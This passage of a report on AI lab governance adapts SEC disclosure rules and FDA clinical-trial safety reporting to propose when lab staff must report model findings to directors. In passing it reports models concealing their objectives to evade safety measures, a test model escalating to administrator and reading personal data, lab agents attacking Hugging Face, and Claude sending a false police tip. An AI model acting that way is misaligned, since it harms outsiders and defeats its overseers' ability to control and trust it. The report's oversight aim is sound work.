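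At many companies the process starts with department heads, who report anything unusual and sign a statement that they have left nothing out. A committee of lawyers, accountants and managers compares the answers, decides what might be material, and sends the serious items to the top executives before the next public report. A lab could easily add its heads of research, model testing and security to the people who sign. The signature matters most when there seems to be nothing to report, because it makes someone answerable for saying so.

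In January 2019, security staff at First American, a title insurer, found a website flaw that exposed more than 800 million images of customers' documents, and they did not fix it on time. When a journalist revealed the flaw in May, executives issued public statements without knowing that staff had found it months earlier. The SEC fined the company about $488,000 for deficient disclosure controls, and it didn't have to prove that investors had lost money or that anyone had lied.

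The penalty was small, and the SEC has not always won such cases. Staff at SolarWinds gave two early signs of a hack severity ratings too low to trigger a report to top executives. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claim about the company's controls, because mistakes in using a reasonable system did not prove that the system was deficient. A lab's system could fail in the same way if an engineer mistakenly labels a strange result "low severity".

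Disclosure controls also usually end with management. They exist so that executives can decide what to tell the public, and executives must tell the board's audit committee only about certain matters, such as serious weaknesses in financial controls and fraud by managers. To inform its directors, a lab would also have to send them the findings from this process.

The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks adds a deadline. A company that discovers an incident must determine "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. If it is, the company must report it publicly within four business days of that decision, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent company news. A company that discovers a theft on Monday and decides on Friday that it is material must file by the following Thursday. It can file before it knows the full effects and add them later, and it can omit technical details that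 would hamper its response. The US attorney general can postpone the filing if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

The four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, so managers could gain time by not deciding. Anthropic's 30-day promise about riskier internal models has the same weakness, but the SEC anticipated it. As an example of unreasonable delay, the SEC's explanation of the rule describes a board committee that deliberately postpones the meeting at which it is supposed to decide whether an incident is material.

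The rule's definition of an incident fits AI labs badly because it covers only unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. The theft of a model's weights would clearly count. An attack by a lab's agents on another company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, probably would not, because the information in danger belongs to the other company.

### Anthropic's prospectus

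Anthropic filed its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, on October 26, 2026. It priced its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on November 19, their first day of trading.

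In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages describing risks in the 335-page prospectus. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models behave badly inside the company, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline".

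According to Ortutay, Anthropic also warns that with AI contributing to its research, progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that the company's success depends largely on having the best models, and that it acknowledges this could conflict with its safety practices. Delaying a release therefore has a financial cost that investors can see. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos from the public as too dangerous while reportedly preparing to list its shares. A finding that keeps a product off the market is material in the ordinary financial sense, so the finance staff will hear about it, but they may not notice a finding that affects only a model for internal use.

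The most specific passage Mills describes is about the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which involved four models. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

Most of the other warnings use "could" or "may", which can mislead if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for presenting privacy flaws as a mere possibility after staff had found one. During the offering, Anthropic changed its own wording from possibility to fact when it disclosed that it had already been late to recognize a significant acceleration in its research. The public record doesn't show whether lawyers, researchers or directors prompted the change. Directors should ask for the same distinction in their own reports, because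 learning that a model has escaped its test environment calls for different decisions than learning that it could.

The offering also gave directors an unusually strong reason to ask questions. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue directors personally over a material error or omission in the documents for a public offering, including a pure omission of required information. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the documents. A director who never asked about a problem may therefore be liable, even though Delaware's duty of oversight usually doesn't make directors liable for problems they never heard about. Liability under the Act depends on what the documents contained when the sale took effect, so it doesn't give directors a reason to ask about a model that finishes training later. The trustees of the LTBT are not directors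 and probably never faced this liability.

Commentators disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Mills called it unusually candid, and a market strategist quoted by Ortutay praised the openness that American markets demand. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, Amodei announced a 14-day wait, which is a small exception to the last point.

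In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) makes the more basic objection that the prospectus covers what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm it could do to everyone else. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University who keeps a register of 103 AI risks with researchers from Oxfam, wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to outsiders. He argues that shareholders may eventually have to pay for some of that harm. This is true of many ordinary harms, such as flawed decisions by customers who trust AI too much, but much less true of a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's value.

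### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI was still privately owned when Anthropic listed. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would publish its own prospectus. The rule against misleading investors already applies whenever OpenAI sells shares privately, but the requirements for disclosure controls and four-day cyber reports generally apply only to public companies. If OpenAI lists, its managers will have to set up many of the reporting procedures that its safety committee could use.

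Under the investor's test, an AI finding is less likely to count as material once a larger company owns the lab, even though the danger to the public is the same. Suppose a finding threatens to wipe out $30 billion of value. That is 30% of an independent lab worth $100 billion, but only 2% of a parent company worth $1.5 trillion. SpaceX, for example, owns an AI lab. It bought Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026 and has been public since June. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors in its prospectus, but these also have to cover rockets and satellites.

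### From a reasonable investor to a reasonable director

A lab could adapt the test so that a finding is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable director would consider it important in deciding whether to train, use or release a model. The virus result in the earlier illustration would then be material, because a director couldn't dismiss ten expected deaths as less than a cent per share. The advice that OpenAI's staff gave on June 27 against stopping an evaluation and the figure of 1.97 would also be material. Because the test includes use, it would also cover findings about models like Anthropic's Model 2, which never come up for a release decision.

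This standard fits the directors' legal responsibilities better than the investor's test does. Anthropic's directors must weigh the interests of outsiders as well as shareholders, and a reasonable OpenAI director would ignore the share price when deciding whether a safety finding matters. Like the investor's test, the standard excludes trivia, and it can cover a danger that nobody thought to list.

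Nobody knows exactly what a reasonable director of an AI lab would want to be told. Christiano might see at once why a strange training result matters, while a former finance chief might need it explained. Judges have used the "reasonable investor" standard for fifty years, but *Securities Law* (2012), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, says that courts, litigants and commentators have struggled to apply it. Perkins Coie's *The Loneliness of Making the Materiality Decision* (2021) describes the company lawyer who has to decide alone whether a fact is material.

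The harder objection is that the managers who apply the test are the people whose projects a report might delay. Managers apply the investor's test too, but outsiders can check their work. If bad news lowers the share price, investors can sue, and their lawyers can eventually demand the internal emails. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, jurors judge importance by the circumstances at the time, so managers don't have to answer for what they could not have known. An unreleased capability has no share price, so if a manager decides that a result is unimportant and nothing goes wrong, the directors may never learn that the question came up.

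Honest managers would also make mistakes. Staff who applied the reasonable-director test in good faith could still have decided not to tell OpenAI's board about ChatGPT, or Anthropic's board about the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

A lab can reduce the problem by having someone outside the project decide what to report, and by keeping a written record of the findings that staff chose not to report. Directors could sample that record and at least see what managers considered too unimportant to pass on. The record would not have helped OpenAI's directors in the case of ChatGPT, since people are unlikely to write down a decision they don't think they need to make.

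Form 8-K's list of reportable events is a better remedy for that kind of mistake. A company must report a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or a director's resignation, whether or not its managers think investors will care. A lab could likewise list events that staff must always report, including every public release, and use the reasonable-director test only for findings not on the list.

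## What can clinical trials teach about reporting danger early?

A company testing a new drug on people often has to act on thin evidence while its managers badly want the product to succeed, and AI labs are in much the same position. Drug regulators leave less to managers' judgment of what is important than securities regulators do. They require the company to answer three fairly concrete questions about each bad event, and they set a deadline measured in days. This gets some warnings out fast, but it also produces thousands of unnecessary urgent reports.

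### From a sick patient to the regulator

A clinical trial's sponsor is the company or institution that runs it, and the investigators are the doctors who treat its patients. In the US, if a patient taking an experimental drug is hospitalized with a failing liver, the investigator must tell the sponsor immediately, even if the drug doesn't seem to be the cause. OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting* covers this duty, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained again in December 2025.

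*IND safety reporting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the sponsor's duties (IND stands for "investigational new drug"). The sponsor has to decide whether the event was serious. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity and birth defects. An event counts as serious if either the sponsor or the doctor thinks it is, so the sponsor can't overrule a doctor who considers it serious.

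The sponsor also has to decide whether the event was unexpected. It checks the investigator's brochure, which tells the trial's doctors about the drug's known risks. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes and the patient's liver tissue is dying, the event is unexpected because it is more severe than the listed risk. A side effect also counts as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only for similar drugs.

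Finally, the sponsor asks whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event, which requires only some evidence. A single case is enough if the injury is rare and drugs are known to cause it, as with some liver damage. For common events, such as heart attacks among elderly patients, the sponsor has to show that they happen more often in patients who take the drug than in those who don't.

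If the answer to all three questions is yes, the sponsor must tell the FDA and every investigator using the drug within 15 calendar days. For a fatal or life-threatening event, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven. The 15 days start when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies, so a sponsor can gain time by deciding slowly, as a company can under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks. The seven days start when the sponsor first receives the information, so deciding slowly doesn't extend that deadline. A sponsor can report early because a report doesn't commit it to the view that the drug was to blame.

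Much of the world uses the same deadlines. Regulators and drug makers from the US, Europe and Japan agreed on them in the 1994 guideline E2A, which the FDA (1995) published the following March. Under E2A, a sponsor that sends a seven-day report has eight more days to send a fuller one. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation sets the same two deadlines for sponsors and normally gives investigators 24 hours to alert the sponsor. The newest international standard for running trials, E6(R3), dates from January 2025. The FDA published it as guidance that September, according to The CRC Toolkit, a website for trial staff.

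### What reviewers missed about fialuridine

In 1993 the National Institutes of Health was testing fialuridine, a promising drug for hepatitis B, on 15 outpatients. For eight weeks the patients had only mild side effects, and the virus in their blood fell steeply. Then the side effects got worse, and in late June one patient's liver failed. The investigators stopped the trial at once, but six more patients became severely ill after they stopped taking the drug. Five of the seven died, and the other two probably survived only because they received liver transplants. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) describes the trial in detail.

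An FDA task force reviewed three earlier trials of fialuridine and a closely related drug. It found ten medical events that might have been signs of liver or pancreas damage. The investigators and sponsors had attributed each one to another plausible cause, such as the patient's hepatitis, another medicine or a gallstone. According to the FDA's *Adverse Experience Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1994), nobody had looked at all the deaths and serious events together and asked whether the drug might have caused them.

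Some of the warning signs also looked like good news. In 24 of the 79 patients in the earlier trials, liver enzymes had risen to more than three times their starting level. This usually means liver damage, but the investigators took it as a sign of success because it can also happen when a hepatitis treatment is working. AI labs have the same difficulty, since a model that solves many more hacking tasks is both more dangerous and a better product.

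The Institute of Medicine, which reviewed the trials at the government's request, thought the task force was judging with hindsight. It noted that enzyme levels were unremarkable in the patients who died, so anyone who had stopped the trial over enzymes would have done so for the wrong reason. It also compared deaths in the earlier trials with the number expected without the drug, assuming annual death rates of 2% to 4% for hepatitis B patients and 10% to 20% for those with HIV. The comparison gave only weak evidence of harm, and under some assumptions fewer patients had died than expected.

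The Institute of Medicine accepted only one of the ten events as a clear early case. Patient 4D took fialuridine for 28 days in August 1992 and died the following January, after an operation that made the cause of death harder to determine. He died in the 27th week after joining the trial, so even a review of all deaths within 26 weeks would have missed him. But the investigators remembered him, because they had discussed his death with the FDA and told the patients in the next trial about it. When they recognized the same pattern in a second patient, they stopped the trial within 12 hours.

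So a review of all the cases together probably would not have prevented the disaster, though remembering one odd case clearly helped to end it sooner. Both groups of reviewers wanted sponsors to keep a cumulative record of bad events. They disagreed about the task force's proposal for a "worst-case" analysis, in which the sponsor assumes that the drug caused every event and then tries to refute this. The Institute of Medicine thought that would doom useful drugs for cancer and AIDS, because patients with those diseases often get worse whatever they take.

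The fialuridine case changed the FDA's rules less than its fame suggests. In 1994 the FDA proposed requiring reports every six months with a worst-case analysis, and recommended that someone who hadn't worked on the trial help prepare them. Most comments opposed these proposals, and the FDA withdrew them in *Expedited Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1997). It did adopt deadlines of 7 and 15 calendar days, but these came from the international guideline and replaced deadlines of 3 and 10 *working* days. In 2010 the FDA adopted a milder version of the task force's idea, making clear that a comparison of event rates between groups can be evidence that a drug caused the events.

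OpenAI's staff also seem to have dealt with the warning signs one at a time before the attack on Hugging Face. A director who saw the agents' message board, the suspicious activity and the server crash on one page would have been more likely to ask what connected them, though, as with fialuridine, nobody can be sure that a combined review would have predicted the attack.

### The committee that sees what the sponsor can't

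Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group independent of the sponsor. It usually includes doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient representative. Members should have no significant financial stake in the result.

In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. The sponsor's managers shouldn't know either, because if they saw halfway through that the drug was doing badly, they might be tempted to change which patients they recruit or what they measure. Someone still has to watch for harm, so a separate statistician compares the groups and sends the results to the committee. The committee meets in private and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but would need a very good reason to carry on against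 the committee's advice.

In 1989 a committee of this kind recommended stopping part of a large trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors were already giving these drugs to heart attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular beats and were therefore expected to save lives. After about ten months, 7.7% of patients taking either of two of the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

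AI labs reverse this arrangement: managers can see every result, while outside directors see only what managers send them. A lab can't blind its managers to what its own model can do, but it could have someone outside the project send the results straight to the directors, as clinical trials do.

However, a monitoring committee does not guarantee safety. The Institute of Medicine recommended independent monitoring for any trial in which patients take a drug for a long time, but it noted that safety monitoring in the fialuridine trials had been exceptionally good and that an independent committee would probably not have changed the outcome.

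### Five looks at the data

Data monitoring committees usually agree on their stopping rules before seeing any results. Otherwise a hopeful committee can always find a reason to wait for more data, or a nervous one can stop a good trial over a run of bad luck. The rules also have to account for how many times the committee will look at the data.

Statisticians measure the difference between two groups with a z-score. This is the difference divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. If the drug has no effect, the z-score will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 5% of the time. Researchers commonly accept that risk for a single test at the end of a trial.

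If a committee checks the data five times at equally spaced points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, nearly three times the intended 5%. It would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the looks were independent, but each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a remedy in which the committee demands overwhelming evidence at first and less as the data build up. For five looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%.

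| Look | Share of data collected | z-score needed to stop | Chance of reaching it at that look if the drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The chances in the last column add up to more than 5% because a trial that crosses one limit by luck will often cross the next one too.

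A lab that tests a model at five points during training has the same problem for each test it repeats. If it runs 20 tests at each point, it makes 100 comparisons. Even if the model is exactly as capable as forecast, a 5% standard will produce an average of about five false alarms, and directors who received them all would soon stop reading them.

The lab can't use the limits in the table unchanged, though. The model changes between tests, so the results don't build up toward a single answer as a trial's do. The limits also make it very hard to stop early. That suits a trial meant to prove a drug works, but monitoring committees often accept weaker evidence when they are looking for harm, and a lab should too.

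Repeating a test on fresh tasks after a surprising result takes less effort and also reduces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two in a row is 5% × 5% = 0.25%. But a test that detects a real capability jump 80% of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time. A lab that told its directors only about confirmed results would miss more than a third of the real jumps. It would do better to report a serious first result as unconfirmed and send the second when it arrives.

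The Institute of Medicine was skeptical of stopping rules in small early trials, which have too few patients for the statistics to work and usually no control group. It also thought nobody could write a rule for every situation. It believed the rules helped mainly by making investigators think beforehand about which results would lead them to act. That applies even more to AI labs, where the tests change with each model.

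### Why most urgent reports tell the FDA nothing

The questions about expectedness and cause are supposed to keep trivial reports out, but sponsors send them anyway. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) called uninterpretable reports "noise" and tightened the definitions to reduce them, in particular by spelling out what counts as evidence that a drug caused an event.

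The 2010 rule didn't work. The number of reports per drug rose slightly after it. From 2006 to 2014, the FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year, or about 70 every working day. Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and other FDA officials later audited a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and found that only 22, or 14%, were informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016).

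*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) gives more of the audit's figures. More than half of the reports described side effects that the sponsor had already listed, so they didn't count as unexpected. Only 38 met all three criteria, and 16 of those concerned events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway. That left about one in seven reports in the sample that were useful to FDA reviewers. The sample was small and came from an office whose patients are very ill, so other offices may receive a larger share of useful reports.

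The officials blamed legal liability, differences between countries' rules and unclear standards for comparing groups. A sponsor loses almost nothing by sending a useless report, but it may be sued for holding back an important one. The Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* reports Jarow's complaint that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often. In 1995, when investigators were already reporting more after fialuridine to protect themselves from blame, the Institute of Medicine warned that a flood of reports could make the ethics boards that oversee trials less sensitive to all of them.

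In December 2025 the FDA (2025) tried again, replacing its 2012 advice to sponsors and revising its recommended ways of comparing groups so that sponsors less often need to find out who is taking the drug. For example, a sponsor can watch the total number of heart attacks in a trial and compare the groups only if there are more than it had predicted. Since April 2026, sponsors have also had to submit urgent reports to a central database instead of as PDF files. The FDA considered submitting PDFs "inefficient and labor intensive" (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). These changes should make patterns easier to find, but sponsors still have the same legal reasons to report too much.

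Managers at an AI lab normally have the opposite incentive, because a report to the directors can delay their project. But if a lab punished silence harshly and never complained about useless reports, its staff would soon over-report as drug sponsors do. A better feature of the drug system is that it separates urgent news from routine news. Besides urgent reports, sponsors send regulators a yearly report that combines the safety data from a drug's whole development program, as *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes. A lab could similarly send its directors a few urgent reports and put minor incidents into a regular table of counts, where a rising number would stand out.

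### From side effects to AI findings

The three questions apply fairly well to AI if the lab writes down, before training a model, what it expects the model to do. That forecast then takes the place of the investigator's brochure.

| Question | In a drug trial | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Is it serious? | Death, hospital stay, lasting incapacity | The model has caused severe harm, or could |
| Is it unexpected? | The brochure doesn't list it, or lists something milder or vaguer | The result is outside the lab's written forecast |
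| Did the product cause it? | Some evidence points to the drug | Some evidence points to the model and not to a faulty test |

A lab should copy the rule that a result counts as serious if either side thinks it is. The tester's opinion would then be enough even if the project's manager disagreed, so the manager couldn't talk a worried tester out of reporting the result.

The drug rule's strict definition of "unexpected" is also useful. Suppose the forecast includes a model finding more software flaws, and in testing the model combines several flaws into a working attack. Under the drug rule's logic, the result is unexpected because it is more severe and more specific than anything in the forecast, even if staff always knew the model would be good at hacking. It would still count as unexpected if other companies' models could do the same.

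However, a lab can easily abuse a forecast by making it too broad. If it predicts a score "between 10 and 90", no result will surprise it. A drug sponsor that lists every imaginable side effect still has to show the list to the FDA and to doctors, who may hesitate to enroll patients. A lab's forecast also needs reviewers, and the directors are the obvious choice. If they receive it before training starts, they can object that the range is too wide, and nobody can widen it later to fit the result.

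Cause is usually easier to establish for AI than for drugs. A model may score well because the answers were in its training data or because the scoring software had a bug, and staff can check for both. They can also run the same model on the same task a hundred times, while a doctor can't repeat a patient's liver failure to find out whether the drug caused it. Until staff have checked, some evidence of cause should be enough, as it is for drugs and was for the investors in *Matrixx*.

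The comparison with clinical trials fails badly for expected dangers. An expected side effect needs no urgent report, however serious it is, because the regulator knew about it when the trial began and the patients accepted the risk. A lab's directors may never have accepted the dangers its staff expect. Anthropic, for example, had warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold for faster AI research, so when it did, this was no longer unexpected. A literal copy of the drug rule would not have required managers to report it urgently to the directors. A lab should therefore ignore whether meeting a capability threshold was expected when deciding whether to report it urgently.

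The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how the questions apply to small incidents. Claude clearly caused it and presumably nobody had forecast it, but it was probably not serious, so it would not have required an urgent report. It would have been counted in the table with the other cases in which Claude worked around a restriction. Directors would then have seen the pattern, which is more worrying than a single tip.

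Another part of the drug rule may fit AI labs even better than the three questions. Sponsors have 15 days to report any result from animal or laboratory tests that suggests a significant risk to people, even if no patient has been hurt. A lab's test of an unreleased model is the same kind of evidence. The rule's guide to which results matter is whether they would ordinarily lead to a safety-related change in the trial. By that standard, whatever persuaded Anthropic to limit its use of Model 2 to places with better controls should have been reported to the directors.

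### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug trial follows a protocol, a plan that sets in advance who gets the drug, at what dose and how the sponsor will measure the results. The protocol made it possible to show that Clovis had counted its patients' responses wrongly. AI labs keep changing their models and tests, which is why Anthropic gave up board approval of its evaluations. But for a single training run, a lab could still set the tests and the scores that would require a report, and record any later changes.

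Control groups are easier for an AI lab than for a clinical trial, at least in internal testing. The lab can give the previous model the same tasks on the same day, which costs little and puts nobody at risk. After a release, however, there is no control group, so if online fraud rises, nobody can easily tell how much of the rise is due to the new model.

In both fields, testing also misses rare events. The Institute of Medicine noted that early trials have 20 to 40 patients and miss most side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 100, there is a 74% chance that no one in a 30-patient trial will be harmed (0.99³⁰). A lab can run far more tests, but its models also do far more work. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A lab that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the behavior. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the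 behavior will occur about ten times a day.

The biggest difference is that the FDA can stop a trial. If the agency concludes that the risk is unreasonable, it can impose a "clinical hold", and no patient may receive the drug until the agency lifts it. It can also end the trial. Sponsors know this when they decide whether to report. No American regulator had this power over AI models in early December 2026, so a lab's governing body has to do the jobs of both the monitoring committee and the FDA.

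Investigators in a clinical trial also know who their subjects are. The subjects have agreed to the risk, and a doctor examines them regularly and will notice if they stop coming. The investigators could therefore contact every fialuridine patient within days. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI didn't know Hugging Face was involved until Hugging Face announced the attack. If a model helps someone write malicious software, the victims may never learn that AI was involved. A lab that waits for reports of harm will hear about only some of it, and late, so its directors need to know what a model can do before anyone has been hurt.

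## Which findings should trigger a report to the governing body?

Researchers have published several lists of what AI labs should report about their models, mostly to governments, regulators and the public. Much of that information would help a board too. But directors can still change a decision, so they need earlier and blunter information than outsiders get. They also need a rule for when staff must send it, and existing proposals cover this least.

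### Proposals written for other readers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs. All three would receive safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and reports of incidents, including near misses. Developers would also describe their safeguards and disclose when these had failed or staff had not used them.

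The restriction on training runs makes no sense for a board. Labs hide their plans from rivals, not from their own directors, and directors can influence a run most easily before it starts. Near misses are worth keeping as a trigger for reports. OpenAI's directors would have learned more from the agents' message board in May 2026 than from a list of harms, because there were no harms to list at that point.

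*Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, is a guide mainly for labs' own evaluation and safety teams, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It offers a single reporting format that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. Whenever a lab starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the model is safe to deploy.

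Directors also need the case against using the model, because the people writing the report may be keen to use it. Directors need reports about older models too, such as the one that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In the guide, signs of misuse by insiders are mainly for confidential reports to regulators. Directors should see these signs as well, unless the insider is a director.

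Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, wrote for public documents and confidential reports to regulators. They cover any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. Their 15 questions deal with capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They would give priority to four:

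- Which worrying behaviors does the lab monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially suited to a board because directors can track the answer over time. If people reviewed 90% of the changes in March and 40% in September, much of the control over the next model would have passed to AI, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. On the second question, a board should ask for actual scores, even though an outsider might have to accept a broad description.

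Charnock and colleagues mention that disclosure can reassure board members, but a board should want reports that can alarm it. The researchers propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a lab's use of internal models changes significantly, but leave the definition of "significant" to future work. Without a definition, a busy manager could decide each time that a change was not significant.

### Three kinds of trigger

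A trigger can compare a result with a fixed level, with the previous model's result or with the lab's forecast. Each comparison misses findings the others would catch.

The threshold for faster AI research is fixed at double the normal speed of progress, which in Anthropic's example turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. At METR's figure of 1.97 times normal speed, the gain would be 9^1.97, or about 76-fold. That misses the threshold, even though a 76-fold gain is the same as an 81-fold gain for any practical purpose.

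The measurement is also much less precise than the threshold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores on a general index of capability had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Whoever chooses the method can therefore decide whether the trigger fires. A lab should set the method along with the threshold. Staff should report as soon as they can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

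A lab can set a trigger based on change without knowing in advance which level of capability is dangerous. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 23% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Any sensible rule based on change would have required the lab to report both results to its directors.

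But OpenAI cautioned that its researchers had changed which tasks they gave the agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and serving code the rest, the overall success rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to three fifths, the rate would rise to 57%, even though the agents had not improved. A lab can avoid this distortion by also giving every model the same fixed set of tasks.

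The choice of measure matters even more. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued for making loss a shared safety measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from the data on 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

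Directors would want to know that progress has sped up, but what they should conclude depends on the cause. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining and then benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. In that case the faster pace may not last, but if AI is making the discoveries, progress may speed up further. A report should give directors both explanations, since they point to different decisions.

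Loss can also stay flat while models become far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A board that relied on loss alone would have learned almost nothing about how much capabilities improved in that time.

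Any single measure can miss an acceleration in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures, and one showed no acceleration, possibly because models got only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. A lab should agree on several measures in advance and report when any of them moves sharply.

The third kind of trigger is a result that falls outside the lab's forecast. Its weakness is that it depends on who made the forecast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. METR's estimate of about 2 times was far above those forecasts. Mowshowitz considers the situation grim but was not surprised by it, so the same measurement would not have triggered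 a report at a lab whose forecasters shared his views.

Forecasts also cover only what someone thought to predict. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Predicting which particular abilities the model will have is much harder, so a lab will often have no forecast for the ability that turns out to matter.

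### One invented case, three triggers

Suppose a lab has a set of 200 hacking tasks, and its policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves half of them. Its current model solved 60, or 30%. Before training a successor, staff forecast a score between 36% and 44%. The successor solves 96 tasks, or 48%.

If the rule requires a report only when the measured success rate reaches 50%, a model that completes 48% of 200 test tasks doesn't trigger one. But with only 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 41% to 55%. If the rule instead requires a report whenever staff can't rule out a true rate of 50%, they have to tell the directors about this result.

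If a change of 10 percentage points triggers a report, the 18-point rise from 30% to 48% must be reported. It is also far too large to be luck. But if the lab had tested two intermediate versions that scored 36% and 42%, the score would have risen six points at a time and never triggered a report. Staff should therefore compare each result with the last one the directors saw, however many versions came in between.

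The forecast trigger fires too, because 48% is above the top of the range. This is the weakest of the three signals, since a model whose true success rate was 44% would score at least 48% by luck about one time in seven. But it is the only one that indicates the lab may be underestimating how fast its models improve, so directors should be more skeptical of the forecast for the next model.

The lab's directors would have learned nothing if it had used only the fixed level, but with all three triggers they would have received one report giving the level, the change and the forecast. Combining triggers doesn't triple the number of reports, because a large gain will usually set off more than one of them.

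### Dangerous abilities

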